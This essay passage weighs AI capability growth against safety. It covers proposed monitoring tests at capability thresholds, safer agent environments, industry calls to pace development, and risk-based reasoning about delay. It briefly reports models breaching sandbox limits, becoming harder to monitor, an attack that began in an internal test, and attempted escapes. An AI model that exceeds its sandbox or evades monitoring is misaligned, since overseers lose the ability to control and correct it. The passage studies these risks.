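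The models in the study are now very old, and the correlations may have changed. More recent evidence is also mixed. Mythos 5.1 respected the limits of its sandbox better than Mythos 5 did, but OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards before models pass each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model. This fits the advice in *Safetywashing*, because a developer could not pass such a test simply by making its model more capable.

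The same check is useful for claims about easier environments. The YoloFS file system passes it because agents using it noticed and reversed hidden damage much more often, while their success on routine tasks hardly changed. The menu-mapping system for Microsoft Office made GPT-5 much more successful, which is a capability gain, but the experiment did not measure harm, so calling it a safety gain too would require separate evidence.

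### What do developers think of the balance?

In 2026 many of the people building the most advanced models warned publicly that capability might outpace safety. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. It asks for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, and says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because planning was better than panicking in a crisis.

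In September Amodei went further and called for slower capability progress, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would reduce failures in public use but would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test.

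Some companies did slow down a little. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to improve safety and security, which it says had a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. They also point out that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, which illustrates how slowly legislation moves.

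Amodei has since proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. This would stop a company from turning every gain in testing speed into faster model development. He still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

These companies have their own interests. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for pacing. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Those interests are a reason to examine the proposed rules carefully, but they don't explain why OpenAI would pause its own training, or why so many employees would sign a statement that might slow their own work.

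The calls are fairly good evidence that people with inside knowledge don't expect safety to keep pace by itself. They are weaker evidence about easier environments, because they mainly concern how fast companies develop stronger models. A company could slow that work and still improve its sandboxes and monitoring. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better testing and evaluation among the uses Amodei's essay gives for the extra time.

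### Facts, values and the chance of catastrophe

Evidence could settle much of the dispute. A company that introduces an easier environment could publish the number of tasks, the failure rate and the harm from each failure before and after the change. Researchers could also check whether developers that save time on testing use it to run more tests or to release earlier. They can study attempted escapes and other near misses, although they can't measure the frequency of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

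Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Faster progress might cure patients who would otherwise die waiting, and Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone has to weigh such benefits against risks to people who may never use AI and did not consent to those risks. People also differ on whether a small chance of an irreversible disaster deserves more weight than its expected harm alone would justify.

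Whether slowing AI down is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If a year's delay would cut that risk by a tenth, the chance of disaster would fall by 2.5 percentage points, which could justify giving up a year of medical progress. Someone who puts the risk at one in 1,000 would expect the same delay to lower it by only 0.01 percentage points, and might reasonably prefer to have the cures a year sooner.
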